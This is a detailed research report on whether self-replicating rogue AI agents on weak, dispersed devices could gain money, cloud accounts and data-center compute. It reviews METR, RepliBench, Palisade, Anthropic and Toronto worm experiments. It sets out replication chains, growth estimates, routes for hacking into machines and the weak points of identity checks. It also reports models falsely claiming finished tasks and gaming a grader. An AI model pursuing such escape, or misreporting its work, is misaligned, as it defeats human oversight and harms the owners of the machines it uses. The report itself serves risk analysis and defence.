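# Whether a weak, dispersed rogue AI could work its way back to rented data-center compute

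## The scenario and where it comes from

Rogue replication is a scenario in AI safety research in which AI agents copy themselves and keep themselves running on machines that no responsible person controls. Researchers have studied it since at least 2023 as one way people could lose control of an AI system. In one version, the AI starts out weak, as copies of a small model running on home computers, office machines and hijacked servers. The copies earn or steal money, open accounts with cloud providers, and eventually rent data-center chips, which can run larger models, or far more copies, than the original machines could.

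Dispersal protects such a population because no single owner can switch all of it off. But it also means that each copy is a small model on a slow machine that may go offline whenever someone closes a laptop. A population limited to such machines could send spam, defraud people and break into badly defended computers, which is roughly what criminals already do with networks of hijacked machines. How much more harm it could do depends partly on whether it can regain powerful hardware.

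### Weights, memory and rented machines

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help or knowledge. Running a trained model to produce output, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it, so a small enough model can run on a desktop computer even if it was trained in a data center.

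Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. Customers send text to the company's servers and get an answer back. Other developers, including Alibaba with its Qwen family, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models matter here because nobody has to steal the weights to get a copy.

A model on its own only turns text into more text. To act, it needs an agent harness, which many papers call "scaffolding". This software gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, stores its memory, and runs it in a loop in which the model proposes an action and the harness carries it out and returns the result. The model and harness together make an agent. The harness is usually tiny compared with the model's weights, which can fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes.

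That size determines which computers can run the model, because running at a useful speed requires holding all the weights in fast memory, ideally the memory on graphics chips. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At the common two bytes each, a model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes. Compression to half a byte each reduces that to 7, with some loss of quality. Many gaming cards have between 8 and 24 gigabytes, which is why *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) can describe 14-billion-parameter models as fit for personal computers. Bigger models need other machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on one data-center card with 80 gigabytes,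 and a 122-billion-parameter one on two. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model would need 244 gigabytes, but its two cards had only 160, so it presumably ran in compressed form. The text that a model is working on takes up additional memory.

Hardware therefore limits model size, and larger models tend to be more capable. In replication trials by Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, the success rate rose from 10% for a 14-billion-parameter model to 70% for one with 123 billion. Models that fit on the same hardware can still become more capable, though. Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, found that the newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, against 19% for the older and much larger one. The samples are small (48 and 47 runs), but it is plausible that the same weak machine can host a better model each year.

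Anyone who lacks the hardware can rent it. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a cloud provider rents out servers or chips by the hour. The customer opens an account, provides a payment method, chooses a machine from a menu and logs in remotely. The provider may first run a know-your-customer (KYC) check to verify who the customer is, and sometimes who owns it and what it intends to do. The machine stays in the provider's building, and the provider can cut it off at any time. Data-center-scale compute, meaning thousands of chips or more, comes through the same kind of business relationship on a much larger scale. Chips running separate copies of a model hardly need to communicate, but chips training a large new model must exchange data constantly over fast links, which is hard to arrange across many small rentals from different providers.

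### The chain of steps

Put in order, the climb looks like this.

1. Run somewhere. A copy needs a first machine with enough memory, and the machine has to stay on long enough for the copy to get something done.
2. Get money, through work, fraud or theft, or from a person who launched the agent and gave it funds.
3. Get an account with a provider that accepts the payment and is satisfied about the customer.
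4. Rent chips, and go on paying for them.
5. Install copies. This means getting the weights onto the new machine, setting up the inference software and the harness, and checking that the new agent responds.
6. Repeat, with the new copies now earning as well.

Whether the loop grows or dies out depends on R, the average number of further copies that a copy sets up before someone removes it or its machine goes offline. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1, even if an occasional copy is very successful. Failure at any step in the loop lowers R. So does a long payback time (how long a copy must run before its surplus income covers the cost of setting up another), because every extra week gives an owner, a bank or a provider another chance to notice the copy.

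R measures how many copies there are, not how capable each one is. Ten thousand copies of a small model are useful for work that divides into independent pieces, but much less useful for problems that none of them can solve alone. To become more capable, the population would have to use its rented chips to run a bigger model. That model would be a different file rather than a copy, most likely an open-weight download given the old harness, instructions and money. It might not pursue the same goals.

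Hacking can also replace steps 2 to 4 of the chain, since a hijacked server requires no payment or identification. Air and colleagues tested this by instructing an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy its own weights and harness to it, and start the replica. In their most striking run, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model began with a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada and moved through three more, in the United States, Finland and India, with each replica attacking the next target. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. In some other runs, the agent worked out that its weights were available on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from its host.

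So models that anyone can download can install copies of themselves and repeat the process, at least in a laboratory. The laboratory conditions made this easier. Each target had one low-difficulty flaw and no layers of defense, and each already contained a data-center chip able to run the model, because the researchers had rented it. Outside the laboratory, machines with such chips are scarcer than ordinary computers, and their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them. The experiment provides almost no evidence about money or accounts, which a population would need if it couldn't find enough suitable machines to hijack.

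A human backer is the other shortcut. Air and colleagues distinguish people who deliberately release self-replicating agents from agents that replicate on their own initiative. People who release an agent deliberately could give it start-up funds and a working account. An agent without a backer would also have to be inclined to try, which Air and colleagues call propensity, as distinct from capability. They measured only capability, but they cite earlier experiments in which more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Their larger Qwen model refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, though whoever holds the weights can try to train away such refusals.

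### From METR's 2023 concept to its 2024 analysis

The best-known version of the idea comes from METR (formerly ARC Evals), a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). It defines a system as capable of ARA to the extent that the system can do four things by itself: make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself; and recognize that a strategy has failed and adopt another. The first three abilities cover most of the chain described above, and every link in the chain depends on the fourth, since signing up with a cloud provider or making a payment will rarely go as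 planned.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require that a system be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk after a leak or theft, when the weights might be available to any agent and malicious people might fine-tune the model further. Open-weight models are normally in this situation, so a definition that required escape from a laboratory would have excluded them.

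Kinniment and colleagues worried about what would happen once copies could proliferate outside human control. An evaluator would then have to consider what thousands or millions of them could do with years of running time. They expected that such copies could spend money to increase their numbers, speed up their own computation, fine-tune themselves, and possibly train more advanced successors. Regaining strong hardware was therefore part of the concept from the start, though the prospect was remote in 2023 because METR's agents could finish only the easiest of twelve related tasks.

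In November 2024, three METR researchers, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, published a fuller analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The account here relies on later works that describe or quote it. Air and colleagues credit it with introducing rogue replication as a distinct threat class, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), cites METR's analysis and lists the steps as making money to fund operations, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies on new systems, and adapting to changed circumstances or security measures. This list is close to the 2023 definition but, at least in this paraphrase, drops self-improvement and adds keeping the copies running despite countermeasures.

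According to the passage on shutdown that Pan and colleagues quote, replication is a likely precursor to serious harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on aims its developers did not intend. The reasoning is that damage is limited as long as people can easily catch a harmful agent and turn it off. Replication gives agents ways of avoiding shutdown, and so raises "the ceiling of misalignment risks". This is a claim about the worst case, and it doesn't establish how likely a population of agents is to get near that ceiling. The argument is also only that replication makes agents harder to switch off, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody could switch them off.

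After its rogue replication analysis, METR turned to other work. The next title on the list of 2024 posts that METR keeps with its newsletter is an evaluation of AI agents against human experts at AI research and development, though the list doesn't include a reason for the shift. An undated talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, describes the aim as a score that rises with danger and whose absolute value shows when mitigations are due. By then, the length of task that a model can complete could stand in for much of replication testing. Grey and Segerie use this measure to put GPT-5 at software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, completed successfully half the time, compared with an estimated threshold of weeks for autonomous replication.

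That comparison quickly became dated. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a summary of METR research from May 2026 by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the most capable models finish almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. If "weeks" is the right threshold, and if skill at software tasks carries over to persuading a bank or a cloud provider, models are now much closer to that threshold than they were. The second assumption looks shakier, because a fraud department doesn't give the clear signal of success that a software task usually does.

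METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a further shift, from assessing the loss-of-control risk of single models to periodically assessing that of each AI company as a whole. These assessments would use capability tests, real-world evidence and information from the companies. In 2026, Hjalmar Wijk, who co-wrote the 2023 paper and the 2024 analysis, co-led the first large study of this kind, which examined what AI models could get away with inside the companies that build them.

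Air and colleagues trace how company policies have also moved away from replication. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. The 2024 version demoted it to a "checkpoint" that does not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version leaves it out of the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved it from its tracked capabilities to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. There are defensible reasons for such a choice, for instance that research ability or hacking skill might become dangerous earlier, but the demotion did not follow from a drop in measured ability. Over the same period, Air and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's Opus models could set up a working replica, using Qwen's weights because the models had no access to their own. The share of non-refused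 runs that succeeded rose from 6% for a model from May 2025 to 81% for one from February 2026.

### How hard is "hard to switch off"?

The basic argument is that an agent that spreads by itself offers no single point of containment, as Air and colleagues note, so defenders have to disable every copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, adds that the copies sit on systems with many different owners, and no party has the authority to order a shutdown across all of them. Instances that a company believes it has retired could persist as a "shadow population" that nobody oversees, even though their actions still trace back to the company.

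Grey and Segerie go further and expect selection. Copies that earn more or better avoid notice would displace the others, shifting the population toward traits that help copies survive. The two authors describe a possible "point of no return" for human oversight. Selection needs variation, however, and copies of one weights file are identical. Differences would have to come from changed instructions, altered harnesses, fine-tuning or a mixture of models. All of these are possible, but fine-tuning, at least, requires computing power, and a population on weak machines has little of it.

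The Rogue Replication Timeline, an independent writer's alternative branch of the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, gives a fictional picture of the endpoint. In it, self-replicating agents emerge in mid-2026 after the release of a capable open-weight model, and number about 100,000 by November. Governments find that they could remove them all only by shutting down most data centers, so they go after the most harmful first. The rogues still lack the computing power for meaningful self-improvement, and in the discussion below the story, its author caps the later population at a few million because the model they run is so large. The story isn't evidence, but it is useful for what it has to assume. Its rogue agents spread through the cloud from the beginning, many with money from the people who launched them, so they are already past the links in question.

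Moving to rented servers would make a rogue AI's copies easier to shut down. A hijacked home computer is a good hiding place because its owner doesn't know what is running on it and isn't looking. The owner of a rented server bills for it every month, keeps an account record, and can turn it off from a control panel. As copies move from home computers to rented servers, the population therefore gains computing power but loses some of the dispersal that made it hard to remove. It could keep a reserve of copies on weak machines and start again after every loss. That would make it persistent in the way hacker groups are, but it might never get very big.

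### Three cases

Writers use "self-replication" for quite different things, and the hardware question comes out differently for each.

An agent may have its own copy of the model weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on other machines, without human supervision, by copying the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment. Pan and colleagues add that the replica must keep running when the original stops. This case has the heavier hardware requirements, because each new copy needs a machine with enough memory for the whole model. It is also the case in which the developer cannot switch the agent off.

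Alternatively, an agent may copy only its harness, instructions and stored memory, and pay an AI company for each request to a model. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, prompted by the rapid spread of the freely available agent harness OpenClaw, discusses such agents. They need hardly any hardware and can use far stronger models than a home computer could hold. But if the company shuts down the server, the agent and its replica both stop, which is why Pan and colleagues left models such as OpenAI's o1 out of their experiments. A harness-only agent also still needs money and an account with a model company, which sees every request the agent makes. If one company cuts it off, it might switch to another. If it instead falls back on an open-weight model on its own machine, it has to carry the model's weights and faces the memory problem that comes with them.

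The remaining case is an unauthorized deployment inside an AI company, where a model with legitimate access to the company's systems starts work that nobody approved. This model doesn't need to work its way back to strong chips, because the company already has them. According to 80,000 Hours, METR concluded in May 2026 that models could start minimal deployments like this at all four companies it studied, but could not yet do meaningful damage with them.

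This report is mainly about an agent that carries its own weights and runs on dispersed machines. It may have begun as one of the other kinds, through weights stolen from a company or a harness that changed its supplier, but an open-weight download is enough to start it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* places rogue replication "at the edge of what deployment-side governance can address". An agent built on downloaded weights may lie beyond that edge, because there may be no deploying organization left to govern. The parties that can still act are the owners of the machines, the firms that move the money, and the cloud providers.

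## What dispersed copies can do before they rent anything

A dispersed population could use machines ranging from gaming computers to gadgets that most owners don't think of as computers. Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examined whether a capable model could run on cheap household devices, at the bottom of that range, and spread between them. Zhou and Freeman linked fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, into a single machine running Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word.

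At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes. A full day of uninterrupted running produces about 34,000 tokens, and an agent uses many of its tokens on reasoning, commands and corrections that no customer would pay for.

At this speed, a copy can't hold a live conversation. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, more than eight times as fast, so a phone scam is impossible, and even a 50-token chat message takes over two minutes to write. Tasks with time limits are also difficult. If a website sends a code that expires after ten minutes, the copy can write only about 230 tokens of reasoning and actions in that time.

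The copies would be too slow to compete for most ordinary paid work. Anthropic estimated that this model, running on these boxes, would take 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new machine, which is a routine technical job. At 0.39 tokens per second, that is roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. A commercial AI service could finish a job of that size much sooner. The copies would be left with work in which delay hardly matters, such as email fraud, where victims don't expect an immediate answer.

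### Splitting a model across weak machines

The slowness comes partly from the boxes and partly from how the researchers had to combine them. Even at half a byte per parameter, Gemma's weights take up 13 gigabytes. Each box has 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, from the Czech news site Volný, or 4 according to Tom's Hardware, so no single box could hold the model.

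A language model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the researchers gave each of the fifteen boxes two layers. To produce a token, each box runs its layers and sends the result to the next box. The model needs that token to compute the next one, so the first box has to wait until the last has finished. In the simplest arrangement, fourteen of the fifteen boxes are idle at any moment. One full pass takes about 2.6 seconds, or 0.17 seconds per box.

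Adding boxes therefore adds memory but doesn't speed up a reply. A copy could keep idle boxes busy by working on several replies at once, if it had memory to spare. That would raise its total output, but each reply would still take at least 43 minutes.

The measurement was also favorable in two ways. Gemma4-26B-A4B uses only about 4 billion of its parameters per token, so it needs far less calculation than its size suggests. The boxes shared a local network, which Tom's Hardware points out has much shorter delays than the open internet. If the boxes were in different homes and each handover took an extra tenth of a second, a pass would take about 4.1 seconds and the 1,000-token reply about 68 minutes.

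The speed of a dispersed population depends much more on how many good graphics cards it has than on how many devices it has in total. A graphics card has to read every active parameter from its memory to produce a token, so memory speed limits how fast it can produce text. An RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could produce at most about 220 tokens per second with a 9-billion-parameter model compressed to 4.5 gigabytes. Even at a tenth of that speed, one gaming computer would produce as much text as more than 800 TV boxes, though from a smaller model.

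Even large numbers of weak devices provide little computing power. Zhou and Freeman considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a criminal network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly Android TV boxes. If each copy of Gemma ran on fifteen boxes, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies. Their combined output would equal that of roughly 40 H100s, the Nvidia data-center chips that cloud providers rent by the hour. Volný gives this figure as a maximum. At that figure, each H100 would match about 3,300 copies, or 50,000 boxes, and all 40 would fit in five ordinary eight-chip servers.

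### Can a small model copy itself?

Anthropic also tested replication, which Volný breaks down into five steps: finding a target on the network, gaining the ability to run programs on it, transferring the weights and supporting software, starting inference, and repeating the process from the new machine. For the full test, the researchers set up eight cloud servers that imitated Android devices and placed an agent on the network. They left a debugging interface open on every device, with no login, so the agent hardly had to break in.

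GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger model for help, but Tom's Hardware reports that they couldn't make meaningful use of this option.

However, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target rather than copying itself. Its own weights take up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server, and shutting down that server would have stopped it. The trial showed that a large model can install small ones on a series of open devices, but the scenario requires a small model to install copies of itself, which the trial did not show.

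The evidence for small models comes from tests of the separate steps. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from small hobbyist boards to Macs, servers and data-center chips. It could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, whereas ordinary malware relies on instructions its author prepared for particular ones. Volný reports that the model's success rate at set-up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when earlier attempts left notes for later ones. Identical copies could therefore improve without fine-tuning by passing notes to one another. If the average attempt takes 40 hours, raising the success rate from 45% to 84% cuts the expected time per success from about 89 hours to 48.

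The open interface made the test unrealistically easy for well-maintained devices, but the test may have been fairly realistic for the worst TV boxes on the market. Zhou and Freeman call their success rate an upper bound for the real world, as La Nouvelle Tribune notes. But Volný points out that some of the cheap boxes in the Kimwolf botnet left the factory with the same interface open.

The researchers say the smallest model that can reliably complete the sequence is still too large for the target devices to run. They expect this minimum size to fall quickly. Zhou and Freeman project that if small models continue to improve at their historical rate, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after".

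The forecast's deadline hasn't passed yet. In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical, based on the October results. The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. The index is a reasonable guide to how fast small models improve overall, but a small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still make more mistakes over a long sequence of actions, which is where the small models in the test went wrong. Even if a small model matched GLM-5.2, the hardware would be as slow as before. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has some commercial interest in how people see the risks of open-weight ones, though this is no reason to doubt the measured speeds.

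### Would the population grow?

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to have a doubling time of days. Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices, at 28 hours each, would take about 6,300 years of agent time. That total is right, but the work would be divided among a growing number of copies. At fifteen devices per copy, two million devices would run about 133,000 copies, and growing to that number from a single copy takes about 17 doublings. If each doubling took 71 to 150 hours and no copy were ever lost, this would take 7 to 15 weeks.

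The assumption about losses is the weak part. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* cites clean-up figures for Mirai, an earlier botnet of household devices. Where internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% where customers received no notice. If the same share of the remaining infections disappeared each day, half would be gone after about four days with quarantine and about seven without notice.

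At these rates, a model split over fifteen boxes would rarely last long enough to set up a successor. The copy stops when any box drops out, unless it has a spare that already holds the same layers. If each box were in a different home, half of such copies would lose a box within about 6 hours under quarantine, or about 12 without it. Setting up a successor takes at least three days, so R, the average number of successors, would be far below 1. Spare boxes would help, but they would use up much of the fleet, and each would have to receive its share of the weights in advance.

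Kimwolf is evidence on the other side, because it grew large despite clean-up efforts. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts it at more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. The TV boxes it infected may stay infected longer than the devices in the Mirai figures did. But Kimwolf ran ordinary malware, which needs only a small program on each device and keeps working when other devices go offline. A population of AI models, each split across several devices, would need much more stable hosts than a criminal botnet does.

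### Breaking into better machines

An agent that can hack could skip the TV boxes and take over computers with good graphics chips. Researchers have tested this kind of spread under increasingly demanding conditions. In the first trials, the agent didn't have to break in anywhere.

An early Fudan University study tested whether two models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, could make working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine, according to a news article reposted on the discussion site SoylentNews. The true rates are very uncertain with so few trials, and nine successes out of ten are compatible with anything from about 55% to almost 100%. A LessWrong essay, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, called the task "rather trivial" because the model mostly had to copy a running instance to another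 file system in about 30 steps. The essay also acknowledged that the system could copy its weights and scaffolding and adjust when it met errors. Later Fudan trials by Pan and colleagues, whose results were described earlier, covered more model sizes, but neither study provides much evidence about getting into someone else's machine.

In a May 2026 experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, models also had to break into the machines they copied themselves to. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) lists three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series and three of Anthropic's Claude Opus among the tested models. The Opus success rate jumped to 81%, which suggests that researchers will soon learn little about the best models from tasks of this difficulty. In the run that passed through four countries, each step took under an hour on average,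 compared with days on TV boxes. Nearly all of this difference in speed comes from the hardware, since every target contained a data-center chip.

Critics focused on how easy the targets were. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals automating known techniques than about an AI spreading on its own. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, concluded that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because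 it measured how agents get onto prepared machines, with no owner trying to remove them afterward.

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. The team released it on a more varied, isolated network of Linux, Windows and household devices with flaws common in real companies. The worm ran open-weight models on its victims' own chips, so each new infection used none of the attacker's computing power. According to the summary on CleverHans, the researchers' website, hijacked machines with graphics chips did the reasoning for lightweight agents on weaker devices.

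Using weak devices as relays for a copy on a stronger machine handles slow hardware much better than splitting a model across devices. A TV box can pass on commands without holding any weights, and a copy on a good graphics card can direct many such boxes. But the weaker devices then depend on the stronger one. When its owner removes the copy, every agent that relied on it stops working until it finds another, so a defender who can identify the few strong machines doesn't need to find the thousands of weak ones.

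Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, gives success rates for what appears to be the same worm. It found vulnerabilities about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then replicated in 88% of cases, for an overall rate of roughly 37%. At that rate, an agent that attempted three suitable targets before anyone removed it would produce 1.1 successors on average, just enough for the number of copies to grow. However, the researchers had supplied ready-made tools for replication, and a real network has fewer suitable targets left as the worm infects them and administrators fix the flaws. David Lie, a Toronto professor who didn't take part in the work, nonetheless called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

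Moving the weights takes time and leaves traces. A 27-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter fills 54 gigabytes. Sending that over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second takes six hours, while a 10-gigabit data-center link takes less than a minute. Tom's Hardware argues that such transfers, together with the constant traffic of a split model, would make the activity very easy to detect. That is probably true on a company network that someone is watching, but most households have no one watching their traffic and would have to rely on their internet provider to notice.

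GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. An AI worm would have to get past these stronger defenses to spread as widely, although GovAI expects many people to try launching worms if AI makes it easier.

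### How much a hijacked chip is worth

By Anthropic's conversion, an H100 produces as much text in one hour as a single copy running on fifteen TV boxes produces in about four and a half months. The chip could also run a far better model than a TV box can. A population of copies that captured even a few data-center machines would therefore skip most of the work of getting back to rented compute. Zhou and Freeman call these chips a clear, high-value target, but The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that their experiments didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centers.

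A hacked server would be difficult to keep. Its owner paid a great deal for it and usually has other work waiting, so unexplained use of its chips soon delays someone's work or wastes money. Once a company notices, it can disconnect the server within minutes. If it also finds the flaw that let the agent in and fixes it on every similar machine, the population loses many hosts at once. Stolen cloud accounts are also hard to keep, because the real customer eventually sees the bill.

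Even a few hours on a strong machine could be useful. A copy running there could write software or solve a technical problem that had been too hard for the dispersed copies, then send them the results before the machine's owner intervened. But the population couldn't count on having the same chips next week. Rented chips stay available as long as the customer keeps paying and the provider doesn't object, so a rogue population has a reason to want money even if it is good at hacking.

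### What the copies bring to a rental attempt

A population without strong chips loses little by spending weeks on an exchange of emails or returning to a provider after a refusal, as long as its copies survive. A large fleet could also make many attempts in parallel. If an action succeeds 1% of the time, it has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts.

But copies with the same weights and instructions tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts would not be independent. If one fails because it lacks a skill, 300 may well fail at the same point. Their notes could help with obstacles that a different approach would overcome, as they did in the set-up tests, but would help much less with a problem beyond the model's ability. A provider that received hundreds of near-identical applications would also have more reason to look at them closely.

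Only one copy needs to obtain money and an account. It could then rent a chip that produces as much output as thousands of the other copies, and take over much of the work that requires speed. However, the small models in Anthropic's tests could not reliably complete a fixed series of technical steps, even though every step had a way through. To rent a first chip, they would have to earn or steal money and deal with a company that has reasons to turn them away.

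## What tests of resource acquisition have found

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI agents can get money, accounts and machines. Most of these tests used large models, with simulated payment services and cloud providers. Agents have become good at renting and operating servers once they have an account. Researchers have much less evidence on whether a real provider would accept an agent as a customer.

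### METR's twelve tasks and what followed

Kinniment and colleagues, whose 2023 study introduced the term ARA, built four simple agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent attempted each of twelve tasks once. The easiest was to find a password in a file system, and one of the hardest was to carry out a complete phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. Two of the tasks, creating a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open-weight model on a rented Amazon server, were direct steps toward running on rented compute.

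The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs, all on four simple tasks, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia or making a phone call through an online service. Many of the failures came from simple mistakes. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but got stuck in a loop looking for its credentials. Another never saved the key file it needed to log in to its Amazon server.

The agents were particularly bad at opening accounts. During the phishing task, one tried to register with two web-hosting companies. It gave up on one when it met a security check, and on the other's site it repeatedly clicked the wrong element. The agents failed at sign-ups so often that the researchers supplied accounts for most tasks, including the one that involved an Amazon server. The study therefore mostly measured what agents could do once a person had given them accounts.

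Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of ARA. They reasoned that an agent that failed most of the twelve tasks almost certainly could not replicate under messy real conditions. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models. Better scaffolding or fine-tuning could help a lot, and the released version of GPT-4 completed a few tasks that an earlier version had failed, even though OpenAI had not fine-tuned it for replication.

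AI companies ran similar tests on newer models, with similar results. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) found that agents built on the first Gemini models were not close to succeeding at most tasks of this kind. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials. One task gave it access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and required it to load an open-weight model there and make it available over the internet. GPT-4o could often log in to a server or create access keys, but it spent much of its time on simple mistakes. A few attempts passed OpenAI's automatic grader but turned out to be failures. In one, GPT-4o had started a web server in the right format with no language model behind it.

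METR then built a larger suite. The version used in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) had 76 tasks in 30 families, plus seven longer AI research tasks. The tasks covered hacking, software engineering, AI research and replication, and took human experts between five minutes and eight hours. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model from China, succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts about 30 minutes. None of the models METR compared could reach an 80% success rate on tasks that took experts longer than 20 minutes.

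METR acknowledged that the suite's tasks were cleaner and more self-contained than real ones, because a computer had to be able to score every task. Such a suite can test whether an agent can set up a web server, but it can't easily test whether a payment company would freeze the agent's money a week later.

### RepliBench

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a benchmark that included sign-ups and identity checks. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) divided autonomous replication into four domains and created 20 task families with 86 individual tasks. They adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out which combinations of events could cause an accident. They started from successful replication, identified the abilities it would require, and broke each one down until they reached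 something they could test.

The tests ran in a sealed environment that simulated outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, wherever possible. This kept the agents from defrauding anyone, but it also meant no real company had to decide whether to do business with them.

| Domain | Example task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification | Strong on cloud websites and cryptocurrency payments, some success at getting money from simulated people, complete failure at the identity check |
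| Obtaining weights | Copy model weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Success against simple security, difficulty with more realistic defenses |
| Replicating onto compute | Install copies across a network, each able to repeat the process | Some parts solved, but weak overall |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling many machines from a fixed specification | Weak, especially at robust deployments built from scratch |

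Black and colleagues tested five frontier models (AISI gave the number as seven in its announcement). The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when only the hardest variants were included. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

These are "pass@10" scores, which count a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so they are more generous than they look. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds once in every 15 tries will still pass about half the time. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model has an ability at all. But the test environment resets completely between attempts, whereas a bank that has just rejected a suspicious customer will have a record of it when the customer tries again.

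Every model failed the identity-check task, which tested whether an agent could satisfy a simple, simulated know-your-customer (KYC) system. According to AISI's *RepliBench* announcement, models without human helpers would therefore face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system. AISI also expected later models to do substantially better on this task, so the 2025 failure is weak evidence about models released since. However, a real check may be much stricter than the simulated one.

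Models are good at renting a server but bad at keeping a system running on it. Renting is easier because cloud websites have well-defined interfaces and extensive public documentation. If an agent chooses a machine that is too small or mistypes a setting, it usually gets an error message and can correct the mistake. A lasting deployment is harder because many of its problems appear later. A disk fills up, a machine restarts or a password expires, and the system has to recover without anyone there to fix it. An identity check gives even less useful feedback, since the customer may receive only a refusal.

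Some failures may have reflected reluctance rather than inability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. The scores may therefore understate what these models could do if someone trained away their reluctance, which can be done cheaply with open-weight models.

### The trend through 2025 and into 2026

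AISI kept using part of the benchmark, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of what an agent would have to do in the real world.

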